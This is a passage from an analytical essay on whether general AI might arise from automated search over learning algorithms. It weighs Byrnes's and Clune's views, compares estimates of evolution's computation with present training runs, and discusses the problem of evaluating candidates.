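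One bit per generation is therefore not a general law, but selection still gets little information from each test. The maximum of 20,000 bits from 10,000 individuals is two bits per lifetime. An algorithm search that uses only rankings has the same problem. Stimpson's sorting experiments kept 4 programs out of 20, so C was log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. A search can get much more information if its evaluator returns more than a score, such as an error message or a list of the cases a program got wrong. Gradient descent gets more still, because each step indicates which way to adjust every weight.

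### What evolution found

The size of the genome also limits what evolution could have built into the brain. Byrnes compares the genome, at under a gigabyte, with the more than 100 trillion connections in the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. Even if the whole genome described only those connections, it would have just one bit for every 17,000 of them. He later corrected this comparison, since the number of connections isn't the amount of information they store, and a perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion connections would store none. But he still thinks almost all of an adult's knowledge comes from experience, even on extremely conservative assumptions.

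On his account, the genome supplies a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. The neocortex and the parts that work with it build a model of the world and choose actions that tend to lead to reward. Other parts of the brain calculate the rewards and handle things like heart rate and the instinctive reaction to spiders. People innately notice some kinds of pattern more readily than others, but they still have to learn the patterns.

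This means the search can look for a much smaller algorithm, one that can learn chemistry rather than one that has that knowledge built in. It also makes each test much longer, because good and bad learning algorithms may perform equally poorly at the start.

A modern search has another advantage over evolution, because it doesn't have to wait for a culture to develop. Early humans had little reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared. Byrnes suggests that this problem helps explain why a technological civilisation took so long to appear. AI developers can avoid it by giving a new learning algorithm a library from the start.

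### The case for designing the learning algorithm by hand

Byrnes thinks that people will write the learning algorithm themselves. He doubts that three claims will all be true of the first general AI, though he finds any two of them plausible together. The first is that an automated outer loop finds the inner algorithm. The second is that the outer loop does the real design work, so that people are left wondering how the result learns. The third is that the inner algorithm is then intelligent without further help from the outer loop, just as people can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

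He prefers to compare evolution to the engineers who write a model's code, the genome to that code, a person's lifetime of learning to the model's training, and an adult to the trained model.

Part of Byrnes's case is that engineers have usually copied what nature made without copying how nature made it. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't run an automated search over many generations of wing designs. This example is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they had no computer to run such a search. Byrnes also points out that people directly invented the standard learning algorithms, such as those that train image classifiers and game-playing programs.

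His explanation for this record is more persuasive than the record itself. Automated design works best for algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, runs thousands of times a second and has to capture countless details, such as the shape and colour of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but rely on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again.

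Slow tests are a serious problem for the search. Suppose a project can train 50 candidates at once, and each takes a year. Picking the best of 50 supplies log₂50, or about 5.6, bits of information, so ten years would supply about 56 bits. Specifying one of Rosin's 32-instruction programs takes about 250 bits, although finding one that sorts takes fewer. Byrnes concludes that with only dozens of bits, an outer loop could do little more than adjust the settings of an algorithm that people had designed. Proxy evaluation, which tests candidates with small, quick training runs, could supply many more bits if those runs reliably predict the results of large ones.

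Byrnes also argues that an algorithm nobody understands would run slowly. A search over neural networks that needs a sorting routine may build one out of matrix multiplications, which could take vastly more computation than ordinary sorting code. This objection is a good one against searching over a network's weights, but it is much weaker against searching over ordinary programs, which compilers can optimise and people can read.

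The case Byrnes considers hardest to rule out is a large trained network that starts out knowing a great deal and can then keep learning by itself. His example in 2021 was GPT-3, an early large language model, which he thought could do this only to a limited extent. He had two reasons to doubt that this approach would go further. Training rewards a network for already knowing the answers, which reduces the pressure to become good at learning new ones. Developers would also have to solve the problem of open-ended learning twice, in the outer loop and again in the network. Language models have since become far more capable of working through new material with their weights fixed, so this case is now harder to dismiss. But the outer loop there is mainly gradient descent on a design that people chose. If it led to general intelligence, evolution would be a better model than Byrnes expected, even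 without any search over algorithms.

### The case for searching

Clune thinks a system that learns to produce general AI, which he calls an AI-generating algorithm, is more likely to succeed first than building AI by hand, though he is highly uncertain. Such a system would search for network designs, learning algorithms, and the environments in which the candidates learn. He thinks the search for environments is the hardest and least studied of the three. A program that learns by playing soccer, Go or the video game Dota against itself may become very good at the game, but it will never learn to write poetry, because the game doesn't require it.

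Clune gives a long list of components that hand-built AI might need, including kinds of memory, attention and exploration, which he says is far from complete. Researchers would have to find the right version of each component and then make dozens or hundreds of them work together. A component that works well in one combination may fail in another. Clune thinks combining them could take a very large team years or decades, in an effort something like the Apollo programme.

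This contradicts Byrnes, who thinks learning algorithms are simple enough for people to design. Both have some evidence. Byrnes cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. People wrote all of the many parts of its learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings. Clune cites searches over network designs, which had produced the best published results on two standard image-recognition tests that researchers had worked on for years. Byrnes doesn't count searches like these, because he thinks they adjust a design whose principles people already understand.

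Clune also appeals to the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. Then they hand-wrote only the parts that detected edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let the network learn everything, which worked better. He expects that learning algorithms will also come to be learned rather than designed by hand, though he thinks hand-built systems will probably stay ahead in the near to middle term. He admits that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and hopes for a search that captures what made evolution work with much less computation. He also calls his approach the only one that we are certain can work, because evolution already did it, but this claim is too strong if human intelligence was a lucky accident.

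Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds the same pattern across 70 years of AI research. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but methods that can use much more computation eventually do better. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and learning had similar success in Go about 20 years later, and statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and sounds in speech recognition. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

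Sutton's argument is compatible with Byrnes's view, although people sometimes take it as support for algorithm search. A learning algorithm that people wrote, running on vast data and hardware, is the kind of general method Sutton recommends. Byrnes cites GPT-3 as evidence of how much a simple, human-designed learning algorithm can do. Sutton's argument supports Clune's view only if the pattern it describes also applies to the learning algorithm itself. Clune thinks it will, and notes that training deep networks also seemed to take a lot of computation in 2010. However, a search multiplies that computation by the number of candidates it trains. More hardware also helps people who design algorithms by hand, since they can use it for longer training runs and more experiments.

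### What later discoveries change

Byrnes wrote that none of the learning algorithms people had heard of came from an automated search over a space of algorithms. Searches have since discovered learning rules such as DiscoRL, a rule for learning from rewards, so that premise is now too strong. But a search can discover a useful rule while people still supply the network, the training setup and the measure of success. To refute the broader argument, a search would have to find the central learning principle of a general AI, with people supplying little more than the conditions for the search. No publicly known system clearly does this.

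The growing use of language models is also starting to blur Byrnes's distinction between engineering and search. He expects engineers to inspect each result, form a hypothesis about how to improve the algorithm, run small tests and try again. A language model can now do some of this inside an automated loop. If such a loop produced the learning algorithm for a general AI, the process would look more like engineering than evolution, as Byrnes expects, but it would still be an algorithm search.

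### Three levels of comparison

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. A comparison with evolution can be about the outer algorithm that does the searching, the inner algorithm it finds, or the inner algorithm's effects on the world. Clune's main claim, that one simple search produced general intelligence and another could, is about the outer algorithm, as are estimates of evolution's total computation. Comparisons between the number of neurons in an animal's brain and the size of an artificial network are about the inner algorithm. Byrnes rejects the comparison for the outer algorithm, but he thinks the learning algorithm that engineers write may well share some principles with the brain's.

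Arguments for a fast takeoff often rely on the third level. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees, yet they came to dominate the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards, so perhaps a small improvement to an AI could have similarly large effects. Whether this is true doesn't depend on whether algorithm search works, since the improvement could also come from code written entirely by people. Evolution was not selecting for technological power, which may have appeared suddenly because selection happened to shift towards the abilities behind it. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, which would make a similar jump less likely. Quintin Pope gives another reason for doubt, that much of the human jump came from culture rather than a better brain.

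## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution's search?

The evolution anchor is the amount of computation that nervous systems did over evolutionary history. Researchers usually measure it in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition. The best-known estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 200 trillion times as much as the largest AI training run on public record. Other estimates range from a few thousand times lower to tens of billions of times higher, mostly because nobody knows how much detail about each neuron a simulation needs.

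### Counting neurons

The basic calculation multiplies the number of animals with neurons alive at one time, the number of neurons per animal, the operations needed to simulate one neuron for a second, and the number of seconds evolution took.

Shulman and Bostrom leave out all evolution before nervous systems. A large part of evolution's work may have gone into the chemistry by which cells get energy, which engineers don't need. Leaving out this early period removes nearly all organisms from the count, since about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects. They count neurons rather than animals because testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary search, and testing a brain probably means simulating it while it develops and learns.

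A fruit fly has 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee nearly a million, but most small insects may have only a few thousand. Assuming that every insect has as many as a fruit fly gives a total of 10²⁴ neurons, so this estimate is deliberately high. Including other animals might raise it to 10²⁵. Humans add little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

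The number of operations per neuron is much harder to estimate. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments can multiply the Hodgkin–Huxley figure by 10,000. A model that lumps neurons together can take a thousandth as much computation per neuron as the very simple model. The estimates therefore range from about 1 to about 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron per simulated second.

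Shulman and Bostrom then ask how fast a computer would need to be to do a billion years of this computation in one year. They estimate 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, a range Bostrom repeated in *Superintelligence*. Over a year, which has about 30 million seconds, those speeds give totals of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end looks like a mistake. Multiplying 10²⁵ neurons by 1 FLOP per second, and then by a billion to fit a billion years into one, gives 10³⁴ FLOP per second rather than 10³¹. The corrected low total is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

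Ajeya Cotra's estimate comes from a 2020 report on when developers could afford to train an AI with effects as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation. She starts from nematodes, tiny worms of which there are perhaps 10²¹ at any time. If each does 10,000 FLOP per second, together they do 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's seven billion people do nearly as much, at 10¹⁵ each, but the human population was tiny for almost all of evolutionary history, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode. Nervous systems appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, which gives a total of 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

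| Input | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |
| FLOP per neuron per second | 1 to 10¹⁰ | About 33 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra doesn't count neurons separately, so the table derives her first two entries from the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode. The two calculations are closer than their totals suggest. With 33 FLOP per neuron per second, Shulman and Bostrom's other inputs would give about 10⁴³, only a hundred times Cotra's figure. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range spans a factor of 10¹⁰, all of it due to the choice of neuron model.

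More biological research may not settle which model is right, because the answer depends on which details of a neuron matter for intelligence. Artificial neural networks can perform many tasks with units much simpler than the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which is some reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

### An estimate from sunlight

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the energy reaching Earth could have supported. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) reviewed criticisms of Cotra's figure and developed an energy-based method that Ege Erdil had proposed.

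Erdil starts from the 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight that Earth receives each year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is lower at lower temperatures. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, this sunlight could power 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then divides by about 10¹¹, because each FLOP probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the minimum, most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, and Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 degrees. That leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

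Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the energy people use per operation. They reason that a joule used by a person yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, since much of that sunlight only warms the air or reflects back into space. They get an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

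These bounds look too low for the method they describe. A billion years of Erdil's energy budget is 4 × 10³³ joules. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on about 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so at that efficiency the budget would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The published bound is about three million times smaller, so the spreadsheet behind it presumably divides by several further factors for wasted energy. Those factors are guesses, which makes 6 × 10⁴⁰ another rough estimate rather than a limit set by physics. It is also uncertain because published estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

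### The gap to present computers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs since. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the Grok 4 figure. On her numbers, the world's animals do as much computation in 50 seconds as the whole Grok 4 run did.

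The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4, in the mid-2040s. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold, gives 18 to 24 years.

Growth this fast would be very hard to sustain for 20 years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that spending on training large models grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending would grow by a factor of about 40 million in 20 years, and a run that costs $100 million today would cost $4 quadrillion, dozens of times the yearly output of the world economy. Chip supply is another limit, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2026). If training runs grow by twice that factor each year, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every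 year, and after 20 years it would be a million times what it is now. If training runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take 36 years instead of 20.

Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. It expects that the growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends. If computation grew only tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate at which ordinary computers were improving when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, closing the gap would take nearly a century.

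A search consists of many training runs, though, so a single run is not quite the right comparison. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of computation on experiments to find the best way to train a model before they commit to a big run. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a standard AI chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a year at full capacity, it would do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the Grok 4 run. At that rate, it would still take about two trillion years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

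### Does the search need a world to evolve in?

Sempere objects that Cotra counts the neurons but leaves out the environment they respond to. How an animal's neurons fire depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution has to include an environment too. Even a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a network.

How much this adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere's simpler example is the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. His more demanding example is a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be far beyond any current supercomputer. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that a billion years of Minecraft would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a billion years of an existing atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. But these figures are for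 one copy of each simulation, and a single Minecraft world could not hold 10²¹ worms.

One respondent to Sempere asked how detailed a simulated environment would fit within Cotra's estimate. In her estimate, animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so spending another 4 × 10²⁴ on the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this provides about 10¹² FLOP per second for every ten-metre square, roughly what a high-end graphics card can do. That would allow fairly detailed physics everywhere. Giving every worm its own graphics card would raise the total computation to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The respondent doubted that the worms mattered much and suggested one card for each human-sized creature, which would fit easily within Cotra's estimate.

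Sempere was not fully convinced, because creatures and objects move between squares and the computers would have to keep the whole world consistent. Another reader noted that simple organisms do a lot of computation outside their neurons. An immune system, for example, solves hard problems with many separate cells, and counting only neurons means treating that computation as part of the environment. Others thought that candidates might need only fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time.

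Shulman and Bostrom also think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably evolve intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature. This seems right about physical detail, since a library of text takes almost no computation to present to a learner and contains far more about chemistry or law than a realistic simulated swamp does. But a search that relies on human writing doesn't repeat what evolution did. Sempere's objection is still a serious one for a blind search that starts from nothing, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the simplest world in which such a search could produce intelligence.

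The most extreme approach would be to simulate every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt report a blogger's estimate that multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, a factor of a million for the rest of nature, and 10¹⁶ seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. They think simulating an atom would take far more than one FLOP per second, but that a rerun of evolution probably wouldn't need this much detail. They also describe a review by Jennifer Lin, who argues that a rerun would have to simulate the relevant parts of bodies and search over brain designs as varied as those evolution explored, but doesn't estimate how much computation either would take.

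### The energy objection

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the roboticist Alan Winfield argues that energy alone makes artificial evolution an unlikely route to superintelligence. His upper bound on the energy that natural evolution used is the total captured by photosynthesis on land and in the sea, about 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). For comparison, humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010.

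For a lower bound, he follows only our direct ancestors, from single cells to early humans. At each stage he multiplies the energy an individual used before reproducing by the population and the number of generations. He gets a total of about 8,000 exajoules, but his table contains an arithmetic error, and his inputs give about 800 exajoules, or a year and a half of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The populations are largely guesses, and the calculation ignores the plants and insects that our ancestors depended on.

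The two bounds differ by a factor of billions, so they are of little use for estimating what an artificial search would need. Winfield's formula for the energy used by the search itself is more useful. It is E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate. Evolving a robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons might take 1,000 generations of 100 candidates. A desktop workstation could do this in ten hours with about 9 million joules, or 90 joules per candidate. Winfield suggests that a candidate as complex as a human brain would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy.

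With the same 100,000 candidates, the search would then use between 0.09 and 9 exajoules, at most about 2% of the world's energy use in 2010. That is an enormous amount for one project but not obviously impossible, and chips have become more efficient since Winfield wrote. He expects the real figure to be much higher, because complex creatures take longer to test and may have to evolve alongside other species. A search for a human-level mind would presumably also need many more than 100,000 candidates.

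His objection is much stronger against a full rerun of evolution. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 160 billion exajoules, or 300 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. No plausible budget covers that, so a search on anything like present hardware has to avoid most of the work that evolution did.

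### How much of evolution's work a search could skip

Much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, and intelligence was sometimes of little use. In very dangerous surroundings, for example, animals may die too young to benefit from a better ability to learn. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and Cotra thinks they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a well-designed search could need many orders of magnitude less computation than evolution, but they can't estimate whether the difference would be 5, 10 or 25 orders.

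Saving five orders of magnitude would cut Cotra's figure to 10³⁶ FLOP, or two billion Grok 4 runs. Saving ten would cut it to 20,000 runs, which fivefold annual growth would reach in about six years. Saving 25 would cut it to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in ten seconds. People have run many larger evolutionary searches without getting anything like a human mind, so savings of 25 orders are hard to believe if Cotra's starting figure is right. If the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range is right instead, the same savings leave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the Grok 4 run.

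One reader of *Superintelligence* suggested possible sources of such savings. Using gradient descent instead of random mutation could save as much as ten orders of magnitude. We might learn as much about a candidate from an hour in a carefully designed environment as from a natural lifetime, which would save about five more. Better mutation rates and similar improvements might save a few more. Together, these would reduce Cotra's figure to around 10²⁴ FLOP, well within the range of present training runs.

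A search over algorithms probably couldn't get all of these savings. The largest applies mainly to training weights within an already chosen design, because there is usually no gradient to follow from one program to another. Short tests also work better for some candidates than others. If Byrnes is right that an early human-like learning algorithm would take months to evaluate, an hour-long test may reveal very little.

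Starting from an existing system is probably a more important way to reduce the computation. Suppose a search could begin with something equivalent to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived about six million years ago. The human population was below ten million before farming. Even if the population had been ten million ever since the split, with each brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's figure for the whole history of nervous systems, but still equivalent to four billion Grok 4 runs. Nobody has yet built a system equivalent to that ancestor. Present AI systems are far better than chimpanzees at some things and worse at others, so there is no obvious way to estimate how much of evolution's path they already cover.

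### What the estimate is good for

Cotra used the evolution anchor, one of six in her report, as a soft upper bound, assuming that human-designed methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks evolutionary algorithms are an inefficient way to search, would reduce this to 3%. The Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* similarly defends her method as useful for setting limits, despite its many weaknesses.

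10⁴¹ FLOP is only a rough limit on blind search, and the true requirement could be higher or lower. Simulating a rich world could raise it by several orders of magnitude, and so could the observation selection effect if evolution on Earth was unusually lucky. Erdil puts the adjustment for that effect at between zero and six orders of magnitude. Even with this uncertainty, a blind rerun is far beyond present computers and would probably remain so for decades even if computing power kept growing. The estimate also doesn't establish that such a search would succeed once computers were powerful enough to run it.

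The estimate has little value as a forecast for a guided search. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late mainly because she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200%. Replacing all her anchors with one based on the human brain would barely have changed the result. Ahuja and Schmidt also find it hard to take the evolution anchor at face value when language models can do so much after training runs equivalent to a few seconds of evolution. A count of animals' neurons leaves out the human writing that these models learn from.

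A guided search can already test many candidates if each test is small. A year on the largest known data centre would cover about a hundred runs the size of Grok 4, or nearly 50 million small runs of 10²¹ FLOP each. The small runs would amount to a lot of searching if they reliably show which algorithms will work at full size, but possibly very little if they don't.

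## What signal could tell the search that a candidate is more intelligent?

An algorithm search needs some way to recognise a better candidate. A language model can write thousands of plausible programs in a day, but finding out which of them learn or reason better may take a long training run for each. Researchers also have to decide what to test them on.

Suppose a project spends a tenth of its time generating candidates and the rest testing them. Making the generator a thousand times faster would shorten the project by only about 10%. A generator that produces better candidates helps more, because the search can stop after fewer tests, but the evaluator still has to identify the good ones. The evaluator also determines which candidates the search selects, so if the evaluator is bad, a faster generator only makes the search select the wrong candidates sooner.

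A fitness signal for intelligence should take little compute, be precise enough to pick up small gains, rise with partial progress, and be hard to raise without the ability the researcher wants. A test of sorting comes close to meeting all four requirements, but no existing test of general intelligence does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Evaluation Problem" and describes it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI system helps to produce the next. The signal would also have to keep working above the human level, where people may no longer be able to check the answers.

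### What a test costs

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used automated search on problems in computer systems, such as spreading work evenly across processors. They think these problems suit the method because researchers can test a solution by running it and measuring its speed or cost. Such searches mostly test candidates in a simulator, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. Each case study took a few hours and cost no more than several tens of dollars, so they could test many useless candidates.

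This works only if the simulator behaves like the real system. According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which also argues for these searches, simulators that are both inexpensive and faithful are hard to build for operating systems or databases. Tests on a real system take much longer. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) describes how trying different workloads, thread counts and kinds of failure can make one round of a search take hours and the whole search take weeks.

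For language models, the loss comes closest to a general score that takes little compute to obtain. It measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, and any improvement in prediction, however small, lowers it. It is also fairly hard to lower without learning something about what the text describes, unless the test text has leaked into the training data. But the loss depends on the choice of text, and it is a poor measure of abilities that developers add after the main training run, such as carrying out a long project. Each measurement also requires a training run, so the score takes little compute only if the run is small.

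### How many runs it takes to see a small gain

Training the same design twice gives slightly different results, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a candidate is truly 0.5 points better than the current design. If each is trained only once, the current design will often score higher.

Researchers usually set two standards for a comparison like this. If there is no real difference, the test should report one at most 5% of the time (the significance level). If there is a real difference of the expected size, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time (the power). The number of runs needed for each design is

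n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ gain)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With noise of 1 and a gain of 0.5, this gives about 63 runs of the candidate and 63 of the current design, though every candidate can share the latter. The number of runs depends on the square of the gain, so detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take about 1,570.

The largest known AI data centre could do nearly 50 million small runs in a year, enough to test about 800,000 candidates at 63 runs each. This is still a large search, but most published improvements to training are small, and a search for gains of 0.1 points could test only about 32,000 candidates.

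Testing many candidates also produces false winners. Suppose a search tests 10,000 candidates, of which ten are better than the current design by 0.5 points and the rest are no better or worse. The test will detect about eight of the ten. It will also pass about 250 of the others, because it wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time and half of those errors favour the candidate. So only about 3% of the apparent winners are real improvements.

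Retesting removes most of these errors. Another 63 runs for each of the 258 winners would leave about six real improvements and six false ones, and a third round would leave about five real ones and probably no false ones. The two extra rounds add less than 3% to the number of runs. Each retest has to use fresh runs because the winners' old scores are biased upward. Among 10,000 identical candidates with 63 runs each, the one with the highest average will typically appear about half a point better than it is, which is as large as the gain the search is meant to detect.

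A search can be less strict than this at some steps. If two designs are half a point apart and each is run once, the better one will score higher about 64% of the time. That result supplies only about 0.06 bits of information, but selection can still make progress, as it does in nature, if good candidates leave more descendants on average. A sensible search would use a few runs to discard the worst candidates and save the long comparisons for the rest.

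### When small runs mislead

A search that relies on proxy evaluation may measure the wrong thing, because some algorithms do much better at full size than in a small test.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

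Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements tested, including the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to transformers, reduced the computation 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total at this scale was under 100-fold.

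They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, and got a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of that total.

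The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from very small models and is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap. But the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale doesn't depend on the exact number.

A search that relied on the small runs would still have chosen the transformer, which was already well ahead in them, but it would have greatly underestimated the transformer's value. The finding is therefore less damaging to proxy evaluation than it may seem, because a search needs to rank candidates correctly.

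The rule for dividing computation between model size and training data is a more worrying case. In 2020, researchers concluded from relatively small models that most extra computation should go into making the model larger. Larger experiments two years later showed that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. A search that relied on the 2020 experiments would have adopted the wrong rule.

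Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Suppose a new design needs 25% more computation than the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency rises by 50% with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be nearly 14 times as efficient as the old design. A search that tested designs only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have rejected it.

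A search could address this by testing each candidate at two or more sizes and extending the trend, but this magnifies the noise. If it tests at two sizes a factor of ten apart and projects to a size 1,000 times larger than the bigger one, the error in the projection is five times the error in each measurement, even if the trend is perfectly straight. Making the projection as precise as the original measurements takes 25 times as many runs at each size.

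*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show how this could limit progress. Capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training computation. With T at 10, doubling A from 20 to 40 leaves capability at 100. With T at 40, the same improvement doubles capability from 800 to 1,600. A search that tested candidates only with T at 10 would measure no gain. This is one source of the compute bottleneck in models of AI growth.

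However, the same work suggests another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that need scale because their computers were growing, which made those algorithms worth looking for. If so, a search with fixed hardware might find different improvements that work at small scale. The historical data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout the period.

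### Partial credit that leads the wrong way

Rosin's sorting searches depended heavily on partial credit, which can make a search much faster. For example, if a lock with 20 switches opens for only one setting, and the only feedback is whether it opens, finding the setting takes about 500,000 tries on average. If the lock also shows how many switches are right, flipping them one at a time takes at most 21 tries.

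But partial credit can also lead the search away from the best candidate. Suppose the score gives one point for every switch that is off, and 100 points if all 20 are on. Every small improvement turns another switch off, so the search ends with all of them off and 20 points, as far as possible from the best setting. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Searching for intelligence may well be deceptive in some respects, since a fixed set of memorised responses can outscore an immature learning algorithm for a long time.

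Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who used the example of breeding bacteria for IQ to illustrate unhelpful scores, proposed a method called novelty search. It ignores the score and keeps the candidates that behave most differently from earlier ones. In their experiments with simulated robots in a maze, robots rewarded for getting close to the exit tended to get stuck in dead ends near it, while robots rewarded for ending up somewhere new usually got out.

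Novelty search works well in a maze because a maze has a limited number of places to go. A program can be useless in an almost unlimited number of ways, so the researcher has to choose which differences count. In the deceptive version of the lock, there are over a million behaviours if every setting counts as different. If only the number of switches that are on matters, there are 21, and the search soon reaches the best one.

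A compromise is to keep the best candidate of each of many types. According to Cheng and colleagues, AlphaEvolve does something similar by keeping a wide variety of good programs in its database along with the highest-scoring ones. This preserves some odd candidates that may prove useful later, but the search still needs a score to decide which ones are good.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

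In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, suppose each of three candidate programs either works or fails, which gives eight possible combinations of results. Whichever program a search tests first works in four of the eight. Testing two programs finds a working one in six, and testing all three finds one in seven. Using the first result to choose the second program makes no difference, because across all eight combinations one program's result provides no information about another's.

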